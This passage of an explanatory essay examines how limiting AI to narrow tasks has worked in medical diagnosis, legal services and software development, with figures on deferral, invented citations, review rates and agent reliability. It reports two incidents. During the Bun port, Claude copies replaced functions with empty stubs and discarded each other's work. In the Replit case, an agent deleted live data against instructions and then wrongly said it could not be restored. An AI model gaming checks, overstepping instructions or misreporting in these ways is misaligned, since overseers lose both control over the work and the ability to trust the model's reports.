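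*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that learns from past cases when to rely on diagnostic software and when to defer to a clinician. For each past case, it needs only the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis. It uses these to identify the scores at which the software has been more reliable than the clinician and those at which it has been less reliable. CoDoC is a practical form of learning to defer because the hospital needs the clinicians' success rate only at each level of the software's score, not for each patient.

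On British mammograms, each judged by two readers and sometimes a third, CoDoC would have cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. Like Leibig and colleagues' study, however, this was a simulation with old scans. It assumed that clinicians would judge the referred scans as they had in their normal work. Bondi and colleagues' experiment with wildlife photographs gives reason to doubt that assumption.

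In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It writes reports only for X-rays that it is highly confident are normal, and sends every other X-ray to a radiologist. The permitted task is reporting normal X-rays, but nobody can tell whether an X-ray is normal without interpreting it, so a confidence threshold has to serve as the allowlist.

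Plesner and colleagues (2023) estimated scoping's effect in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, using X-rays of 1,529 patients from Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of them abnormal and 429 normal. Working alone, the software would have reported 130 as normal, and 120 of them were. Its coverage was therefore only 8.5%, and its selective risk was 7.7%. That risk is less alarming than it sounds, because only one of the ten abnormal X-rays labeled normal showed a critical problem, and the hospitals' radiologists had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in their ordinary reports.

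The selective risk also depends heavily on what share of the X-rays are normal. The software cleared 28% of the normal X-rays and 0.9% of the abnormal ones. At the same rates, a centre where 90% of X-rays are normal would get 252 correct reports and about one wrong one per 1,000 patients. Its selective risk would be about 0.4%, and coverage would rise to about 25%. A hospital with many very sick patients would gain little from the system, but a centre that mostly screens healthy people could gain a good deal if its abnormal X-rays are no harder to recognise than those in the study.

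### A system that may ask but not advise

A conversational system needs another kind of limit, because patients can raise any subject. Google's guardrailed AMIE may ask patients about their symptoms and history, but it may not give them individual medical advice. After the conversation, it gives a physician a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a proposed plan. The physician can edit all three and must approve any diagnosis or treatment before the patient hears about it.

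Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios and communicated by text. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did the same job as the AI, under the same ban on giving advice, and other physicians supervised both groups. Evaluators who did not know whether the AI or a clinician had conducted each interview rated the AI's interviews and summaries more highly than the clinicians'. The supervised decisions that followed the AI's interviews were also better.

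The comparison probably favors the AI. Clinicians do not normally interview a patient while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates clinicians' performance. The patients were also actors, with no illness that could worsen while they waited for the physician.

The limit depends on meaning, like the refund agent's rule on injuries. A patient who is asked "Does the pain spread to your arm?" may take the question as a hint that she is having a heart attack. The rule reliably prevents the system from acting on a wrong diagnosis by itself, because a physician has to approve the plan first. The physician doesn't have to conduct the interview but still has to make the decision, and can still approve a mistake. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the physician may have no reason to suspect that it matters, as with the blood test that Doctronic's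 system could not see.

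## What has scoping achieved in law?

Before the first patient used Doctronic's AI, Utah listed the drugs it may renew. Lawyers mostly took up AI without a similar list of permitted tasks. According to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, and people who represent themselves use them too. Courts have mostly dealt with bad results afterwards, by punishing whoever filed them.

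### Invented citations

The best-known AI error in legal work is citing a court decision that does not exist. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge questioned them, the lawyers stood by the decisions and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had recorded 2,334 cases involving invented material by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 206 in July 2025 (NPR, 2025). With a few exceptions, he counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so the total leaves out fakes that no judge noticed. Of the 2,184 cases listed in October, 1,492 were American (Vaquill,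 2026), but American court records are also easier to search than most.

Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but some involve experienced lawyers. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent that apparently came from an AI answer in a web search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

Courts hold whoever files a document responsible for its errors, and they need not find out what went wrong with the software. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain the citations, but she denied using generative AI to write that part. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not determine where the citations came from. The court removed them and the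 arguments attached to them, so the client lost part of the appeal despite having no role in checking or signing the brief. It also referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their filings whether or not they use AI.

English judges take a similar view. Dame Victoria Sharp ruled that lawyers who cite non-existent cases have probably breached their duty not to mislead the court, according to a summary by Pinsent Masons, a large law firm. Penalties range from public censure to prison. In 2026, Pinsent Masons had to refer itself to its regulator after misleading the High Court with results from an AI search, according to Slaughter and May.

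Judges have also ruled out a task. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement it could write. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In effect, the court added one task to a blocklist, but only after the statement had reached a court.

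Invented citations should be among the easiest AI errors to stop, because anyone can look up a case in a free online collection within a minute or two, and a lawyer who doesn't check risks her career. Yet getting caught doesn't always stop lawyers from repeating the error. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing invented cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more.

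We can't calculate a catch rate from these stories, because nobody counts the fakes that lawyers remove before filing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) measured invented citations more systematically in science. It audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that nearly 147,000 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. If people often skip a one-minute check, a law firm or a clinic should not assume that they will do an hour-long one.

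The number of new court cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, though that figure will rise. He attributes the decline mainly to better models. Stanford researchers also found that the newest models hardly ever invent references, according to a Russian magazine article, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

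Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem in court. He told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits. But in the same article, a New York judge points out that the other side and the court also lose time and money. Better models will probably make invented cases rare, leaving errors that are harder to spot.

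### Errors that take longer to find

Legal publishers tried to prevent invented citations by connecting the model to a search engine. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches a collection of real documents, and the model then writes an answer from the results. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues tested research tools of this kind from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it.

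UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* notes that the tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. At those rates, a lawyer who asked ten questions could expect two or three bad answers. The products have changed since, so these rates are out of date. The definition of hallucination is still useful because it includes answers that cite a real case but describe it wrongly, a mistake that checking whether the case exists would not reveal.

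Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. To correct the filing properly, he would have had to read the decisions. He led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained employees. The court fined him $2,500 personally and did not punish the firm.

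Legal tasks therefore differ in how much a reviewer has to do, and in who is able to do it.

| The AI's error | How a reviewer could find it | Who could do this |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a case that does not exist | Look up the citation | Anyone |
| Gets a date or sum wrong in a letter | Compare it with the invoice | The client |
| Misreports a party's own documents | Compare the summary with the documents | The party who supplied them |
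| Misdescribes a real case | Read the decision | A lawyer, or a patient layperson |
| Overlooks a case that defeats the argument | Repeat the research | A lawyer |
| Makes an argument that quietly harms the client | Think through the whole case | An experienced lawyer |

A model may be equally accurate at two of these tasks but fit for only one of them, depending on whether the person reading the result can check it. A freelance designer, for example, can confirm the amount on an unpaid invoice but probably can't tell whether a precedent applies to her contract.

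### Small debts without case law

Garfield.Law is built around roughly that division. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised it as the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services there. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, as far as trial. According to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025), it acts only for claimants and charges £2 for a letter. It can also prepare claim forms, propose settlements and reply to documents the client receives.

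The system may not propose case law, which the SRA calls a high-risk area for language models. Garfield's clients probably lose little from this restriction, since many debt claims depend on whether somebody did the work and whether the customer paid. The restriction also removes the output that clients are least able to check. Garfield takes each step only with the client's approval, and most clients know their own invoices far better than they know the law.

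The limit is easier to enforce than most limits on subject matter because citations have a recognisable form that ordinary code could search for in every draft. But code could not stop the model from misstating a legal rule without citing anything. For errors like that, the SRA relies on people. It sought assurance that the firm had processes for checking quality, and the firm planned closer oversight of claims in the launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. A client whose claim goes badly can therefore hold somebody to account, which she could not do if she had asked a chatbot.

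Garfield says that users started more than 600 claims in just over a year and that it recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*. That is about £830 per claim started. Its first win at trial was for a freelance consultant who claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that, after a three-hour hearing, the judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed her client's counterclaim. Her legal costs were roughly £400, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First*.

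These results suggest that the service works for at least some people, but they are weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes. The totals come from the company and don't show how many claims failed, or how many debtors would have paid after an ordinary reminder. Garfield prepared the paperwork for the trial, but a human advocate argued the case. In a better test, solicitors would review a random sample of finished claims, including those that clients dropped, and record every mistake.

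### Arbitration on documents alone

In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute let a private arbitrator decide it instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025, at first only for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. Limiting the system to documents excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable. The association explained in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that starting with a narrow use had allowed it to test the system's accuracy and oversight. According to Mondaq, it trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association answered "Not yet" when asked whether the system suits complex or subjective cases.

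American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps of a case:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, then corrects the AI's summary of them.
2. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. Both sides can comment.
3. The AI analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can respond to the analysis.
4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, changes whatever needs changing, and issues the final version.

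The parties are well placed to do the checking in the first two steps. Nobody knows a builder's documents better than the builder, or has more reason to object if the AI misreads them. After that, only the arbitrator checks the AI's work, and the parties never see the analysis or the draft award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for comments, and the arbitrator can then correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If the AI misread a clause about late delivery in its analysis and the arbitrator missed the mistake, the builder would learn of it from the final award, when the arbitrator could no longer change the decision.

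The AAA says on its website that the AI does not decide cases. But by accepting the rules, both sides consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may lean on it too heavily, as reviewers in other fields do. The AAA could measure this by asking a second arbitrator to decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft, and by publishing how often arbitrators change the outcome.

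Courts may also want to know how much an arbitrator relied on AI. A Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied on it too much, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect this when the award contains no obvious hallucinations. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), it is still unsettled how much automation US federal arbitration law permits.

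So far, the limits have mostly kept cases away. By March 2026, the AAA's AI arbitrator had issued no awards, partly because both sides must agree to use it (Quinn Emanuel, *The AI Arbitrator*, 2026). A company that gains from delay has little reason to accept a faster process. Lawyers were also reluctant to be the first to use it (Simson, *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, 2026).

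The AAA has nevertheless opened the system to other commercial disputes, still limited to two-party cases decided on documents alone. It says "early results" from construction cases show that they finished 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Quinn Emanuel gave similar figures in May 2026, but the same article reported that no award had been issued by March, so the figures may be projections or rest on very few cases. Savings in time and money also don't show that the awards are right. The other commercial disputes are a new class of task, and a system trained on construction awards needs to be tested on them separately.

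The rules already let both sides agree at the start that the award will be advisory, so a mistaken award would bind nobody. A cautious company might want that option, because once both sides have accepted the process, neither can withdraw the case alone. The case leaves the system only if both sides agree, a third party becomes involved, or the AAA decides that the case does not fit.

### People without a lawyer

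A narrow tool protects the people it serves, but the people it excludes still need help. Suppose a plumber receives a claim form that Garfield drafted for one of his suppliers. He can't use Garfield to answer it, because the firm acts only for claimants. If he can't afford a solicitor, he may well ask a general chatbot, which has no rule against proposing case law. OpenAI's terms forbid tailored legal advice without a licensed professional, but its models still give it.

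The plumber is also badly placed to judge the answer. The Stanford researchers who found fewer invented references also found that models had become more inclined to agree with their users, which is dangerous for someone with a weak case. Courts do not always make allowances for people in his position. In one of Charlotin's early entries, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a litigant without a lawyer who had cited two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's costs. In another, an Australian court rejected an unrepresented man's appeal, which relied on fictitious authorities, but imposed no penalty.

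Narrow tools probably did not cause much of this harm. Garfield handles one kind of claim in one jurisdiction, and the AI Arbitrator had not decided any cases by the spring of 2026, but people without lawyers were already citing invented cases in 2023. Most of them probably used a chatbot because they had no alternative, not because a narrower tool had turned them away. Scoping has so far left most of their risk unchanged. It could begin to shift harm onto defendants if cheap tools lead claimants to bring many more claims against people who have no comparable help.

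The access-to-justice argument is that strict limits would hurt the people they are meant to protect. Paul Philip, the SRA's chief executive, said that with so many people and small businesses struggling to get legal help, "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge". Without an AI tool, people owed a few hundred pounds often write off the money. Suppose 100 freelancers are each owed £500 and none of them would pay a solicitor. If a tool helps 60 recover the money, they gain £30,000 before fees. If five others lose good claims because of its mistakes, they are worse off than they would have been with a competent solicitor, but compared with giving up they have lost only the court fee and some time.

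This argument is strong for claimants but weaker for the people they pursue, who never chose to rely on the tool. If six of the 60 payments came from people who owed nothing but didn't know how to defend themselves, £3,000 of the gain is their loss. The reasoning that supports Garfield therefore also supports a similar service for defendants, with the same ban on case law and a solicitor accountable for the results. It might be harder to build, because a defence can raise questions of law that a simple claim for an unpaid invoice doesn't.

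Courts could also protect people who use tools that nobody has scoped. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks' article, builds free tools for checking AI's work against real court records, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. A court's filing system could run a similar check on every document and send the filer a list of the citations it could not find, before a judge or an opponent spends time on them. The check would work regardless of who wrote the document or what software they used, and the plumber would not have to know that he needed it. A person would have to handle the exceptions, since a real but obscure decision may be missing from the database. The check would not detect that a chatbot had misdescribed a real case, so the plumber could still lose for that reason.

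## What has scoping achieved in software development?

Companies have handed more of their work to AI models in programming than in medicine or law. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that one mid-sized software company credited AI with about 90% of its code changes by April 2026.

Programmers can do this because they have quick, easy ways to find mistakes and undo them. A test is a short program that runs the code and compares the result with the right answer. The online shop's programmers might have one that requests a $40 refund and checks that $40 goes back to the card. It takes a fraction of a second, and they can run thousands like it on every change. Version control software, usually Git, stores every earlier version of the code, so a programmer can revert a bad change with one command.

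In the formula for residual harm, tests raise the share of errors caught, and version control lowers the harm done by the rest. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to the shop's website and gets 100 wrong. Tests catch 80 of them, and programmers notice and revert the other 20 within a day, at a cost of $50 each, so the residual harm is $1,000. The clinic's 1,000 opioid renewals did $200,000 of harm, even though their error rate was only a twentieth as high.

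### Where tests and version control stop helping

Version control can restore the code but can't undo what the code has already done. If a bad change makes a shop's software pay every refund twice, a programmer can revert the change in a minute, but if the fault ran all weekend, several hundred customers already have the extra money. Deployment, which means putting new code into live use, is therefore riskier than writing the code. Changing the production database, which holds the live records of customers and orders, is riskier still. Version control doesn't normally store those records, so if they are damaged, the shop can recover them only from a backup and loses whatever came in after that backup was made.

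Tests are also poor at finding security flaws, because they mostly check that software does what it should, and a security flaw lets it do something it shouldn't. The shop may test that a customer can see her own orders without testing that other customers' orders are hidden from her. Code that shows her everyone's orders would then pass. Reverting the code after a stranger has copied those records would not undo the leak.

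Code that works but that nobody understands does slower damage. Other code comes to depend on it, and when it fails a year later, nobody knows how to repair it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for signs of this in the code of 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes with no trace of AI, the figure was 46%, which suggests that people were examining all code less closely. These figures are only indirect evidence, because a reviewer can understand code without commenting on it.

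Code review may be lightest where it would help most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added to the shared code. In the open-source projects it covered, most pull requests made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than the core members who knew it best.

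### Errors add up over long tasks

An agent that builds a feature may take dozens of steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

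An agent that is almost perfect on single steps can therefore fail at 40% of long tasks. It can fail far less often if it runs tests as it works. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps, but tests after each step catch 90% of its errors and it fixes those. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an error behind, and the chance of finishing 50 steps with no errors remaining rises from 61% to 95%.

Errors at different steps are rarely quite independent. An agent that misunderstands the job at the start will get many later steps wrong for the same reason. If 1% of steps have errors, a 50-step task has half an error on average. If those errors always came ten at a time, 95% of tasks would have none. A company can't calculate how often an agent will finish a job from its per-step reliability alone, so it has to test whole jobs.

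METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, does this with a large set of software tasks. It measures the length of each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it will succeed four times in five. How long the agent itself takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve that can be written as

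chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, and the 99% horizon is h divided by 99. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of three hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, gives a horizon of about 4.9 hours for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving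 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used much longer tasks.

Which horizon matters depends on what happens when the agent fails. If the shop's tests reliably reject bad work, an agent that succeeds half the time is useful, because a failure wastes only some computing time. If the agent is changing live customer records, even the 80% horizon is far too lenient, since it allows one failure in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) points out that two numbers, h and b, determine that whole curve, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.

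You also can't tell from a horizon which tasks an agent will fail. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, and if every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64. So trying again often won't help, but a company that can find out which tasks are in the reliable third can give the agent only those.

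Length is a weak guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from two to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Splitting a five-hour job into half-hour pieces and checking each one might therefore help a lot, but splitting it further into three-minute pieces might add very little.

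METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The METR-based estimates of the length of task a model can complete with 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the METR figures from a general index of capabilities, so the ratios are rough, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

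Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar divide in the November update, with models continuing to improve exponentially at some tasks but lagging where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### A port with a million checks

The strongest case for letting agents work on a huge scale comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and he thought three engineers would need about a year. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000. This is his own account,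 and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

The job suited an agent unusually well. The old program defined the right behaviour in every case, and Sumner asked for a near line-by-line translation without improvements. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. They made more than a million checks on each operating system. Users did not get the new version until Sumner chose to release it.

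He added several checks of his own:

- Claude wrote guides for translating Zig into Rust, which Sumner read, and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445.
- Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without its author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- Sumner watched the work for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.
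- Before merging, he made sure that all the tests passed on all six platforms, and that nobody had deleted any or set them to be skipped.

The last check matters because agents sometimes satisfy an instruction without doing the job. When asked to make the code compile, some copies of Claude put empty functions in place of those that would not compile. Reviewers were then given a rule to reject elaborate workarounds, and the substitutions stopped within hours.

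A few minutes into the main run, copies of Claude that shared a folder began using Git commands that set aside or discard uncommitted work, including each other's. Sumner banned those commands in the instructions. For tests that could exhaust the machine's memory, he wanted stronger isolation than an instruction could provide, so he had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

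By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, people had found 19 regressions (things that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did). Bun's developers have fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, Claude translated a Zig check into a Rust check that the compiler removes from the version users get, along with a necessary step inside it, so the program failed for users but worked in the developers' debugging version. In another, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

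Nineteen known regressions in about a million added lines is very few, and Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. But each of the 19 got past the tests and the reviewers, which were copies of the model that wrote the code. Since the merge, Bun's developers have run 11 rounds of AI security review and a program that continuously feeds random input to parts of Bun, which led to about 15 fixes.

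Outsiders have confirmed some of this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on a very large number of computers. The database company Prisma had found that the old version's database connections stopped working after a pause, and told Sumner that the new version handled this perfectly. The stable release followed on August 20, according to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026).

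The port also mostly avoided producing code that nobody understands. Sumner says the translation was so literal that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust. A company that asked an agent for a million lines of new features would have no old version to compare them with, and no programmer who already knew how they worked.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted live data from an app belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business network SaaStr. Lemkin had clearly told it not to make changes, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, and the agent did not ask for confirmation. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

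The harm was limited. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* notes that the app was a demonstration, although its records were real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Without a backup, he might have lost the records permanently. He might also have given up on them if he had believed the agent. A company should therefore test what it can restore before an accident, rather than rely on what the agent that caused the accident tells it.

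The agent could do this because Replit then used a single database for previews, tests and live data. The only barrier was an instruction to leave the code alone, and it failed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would separate the development and production databases, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, just as the payment tool rejects refunds above $100. But the agent can still affect that database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. The user has to approve this step but may not know what she is approving. For example, if the agent deletes a column of telephone numbers during development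 and the user publishes without noticing, the live numbers could be deleted too.

### Permission levels and test environments

Coding agents now usually offer several permission levels, which differ in what the agent may do before a person looks at its work. A company can choose a level for each type of task.

| Level | What the agent may do alone | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Read the code and suggest changes | Somebody follows a bad plan |
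| Ask first | Nothing that changes files or runs commands | A person approves a harmful command out of habit |
| Free in a copy | Edit and run anything in a separate test environment | The agent wastes time or destroys its own unsaved work |
| Merge | Add changes to the shared code | Defects that tests miss reach colleagues, then users |
| Live access | Deploy code and change production data | Lost data, wrong payments, leaked records |

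Having the agent ask first, which seems the safest option after planning, depends on somebody reading every request. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands in a day may not read the next one. A separate test environment, which holds a copy of the code and invented customer records, makes most of those requests unnecessary. If the agent deletes the whole database there, the shop loses only a few minutes. For most coding tasks, letting the agent work freely in such a copy is therefore faster and safer than having it ask for permission while it has access to live data.

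The copy must be properly separate. If the shop leaves the production database password in the test environment, an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find it. The invented customer records must also resemble the real ones, including their errors and gaps, or code that works in testing will fail on real data. A company can limit the damage from such failures by deploying a change to a small share of users first and stopping if errors rise.

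### Twice the output, half the discussion

A test environment delays the decision about which changes may join the shared code. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people increasingly left that decision to software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

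Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused only part of this rise. The study's main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. This estimate compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies would probably see a smaller increase.

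The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that total harm stayed the same, because residual harm depends on the number of errors as well as the rate. Allowing for heavier use of AI, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they leave out undiscovered security flaws and faults that a developer fixed with a new change instead of restoring the old code.

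Review changed much more than the revert rate did.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company produced about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that nobody but the author had reviewed rose from about 11% to about 32%, so their number rose about ninefold. The share of changes that developers reverted stayed about level. That may be because human review had never caught much that tests and AI reviewers would miss, or because people now find fewer of the mistakes, and the revert rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

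Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams at other companies are also adopting AI review because they have too many pull requests to read. In the paper's survey, 79% of developers used AI to help them understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% let it produce review comments by itself.

### Merging by risk score

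If people can't review every change, the company has to choose which ones they skip. He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review. One way is to apply selective prediction to code changes by giving each one a risk score, based on features such as its size, the files it touches, how well tests cover those files, and how often similar changes have caused failures. Changes that score below a threshold merge once they pass the tests and an AI review, and the rest wait for a person.

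Suppose the shop's programmers and agents make 1,000 changes a month, and 20 of those changes contain a serious defect that the tests miss. Reviewers have time to read 400 changes carefully and catch half the defects in what they read.

| How reviewers spend their time | Defects they see | Defects they catch |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 1,000, catching one defect in five | 20 | 4 |
| Read 400 at random | 8 | 4 |
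| Read the 400 with the highest risk scores | 16 | 8 |

If the score puts 16 of the 20 defects in the riskiest 400 changes, reviewers catch twice as many defects with the same amount of work. The other four defects still merge unreviewed. If one of them exposes customers' records, it may do more harm than the other 19 together, so the score should reflect how much damage a change could do as well as how likely it is to fail.

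Some changes should go to a person whatever their score. For the shop, these would include any change to payments, passwords or the structure of the database, because reverting the code would not undo the harm. They should also include changes to the tests and the scoring system, because an agent that can weaken a test can get almost anything merged.

Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. Its revert figures combine those changes with ones that people had read, so they can't show whether automatic approval was safe. Spot checks would also be slow to settle the question. In the shop's example, a random sample of 60 from the 600 unreviewed changes would contain a serious defect less than half the time, and the reviewer would miss half of those defects. The shop would learn more by tracing every live failure to the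 change that caused it and recording whether a person had read it. After a year, it could compare the failure rates of read and unread changes, and move the threshold if the unread ones were doing more harm than it had assumed.
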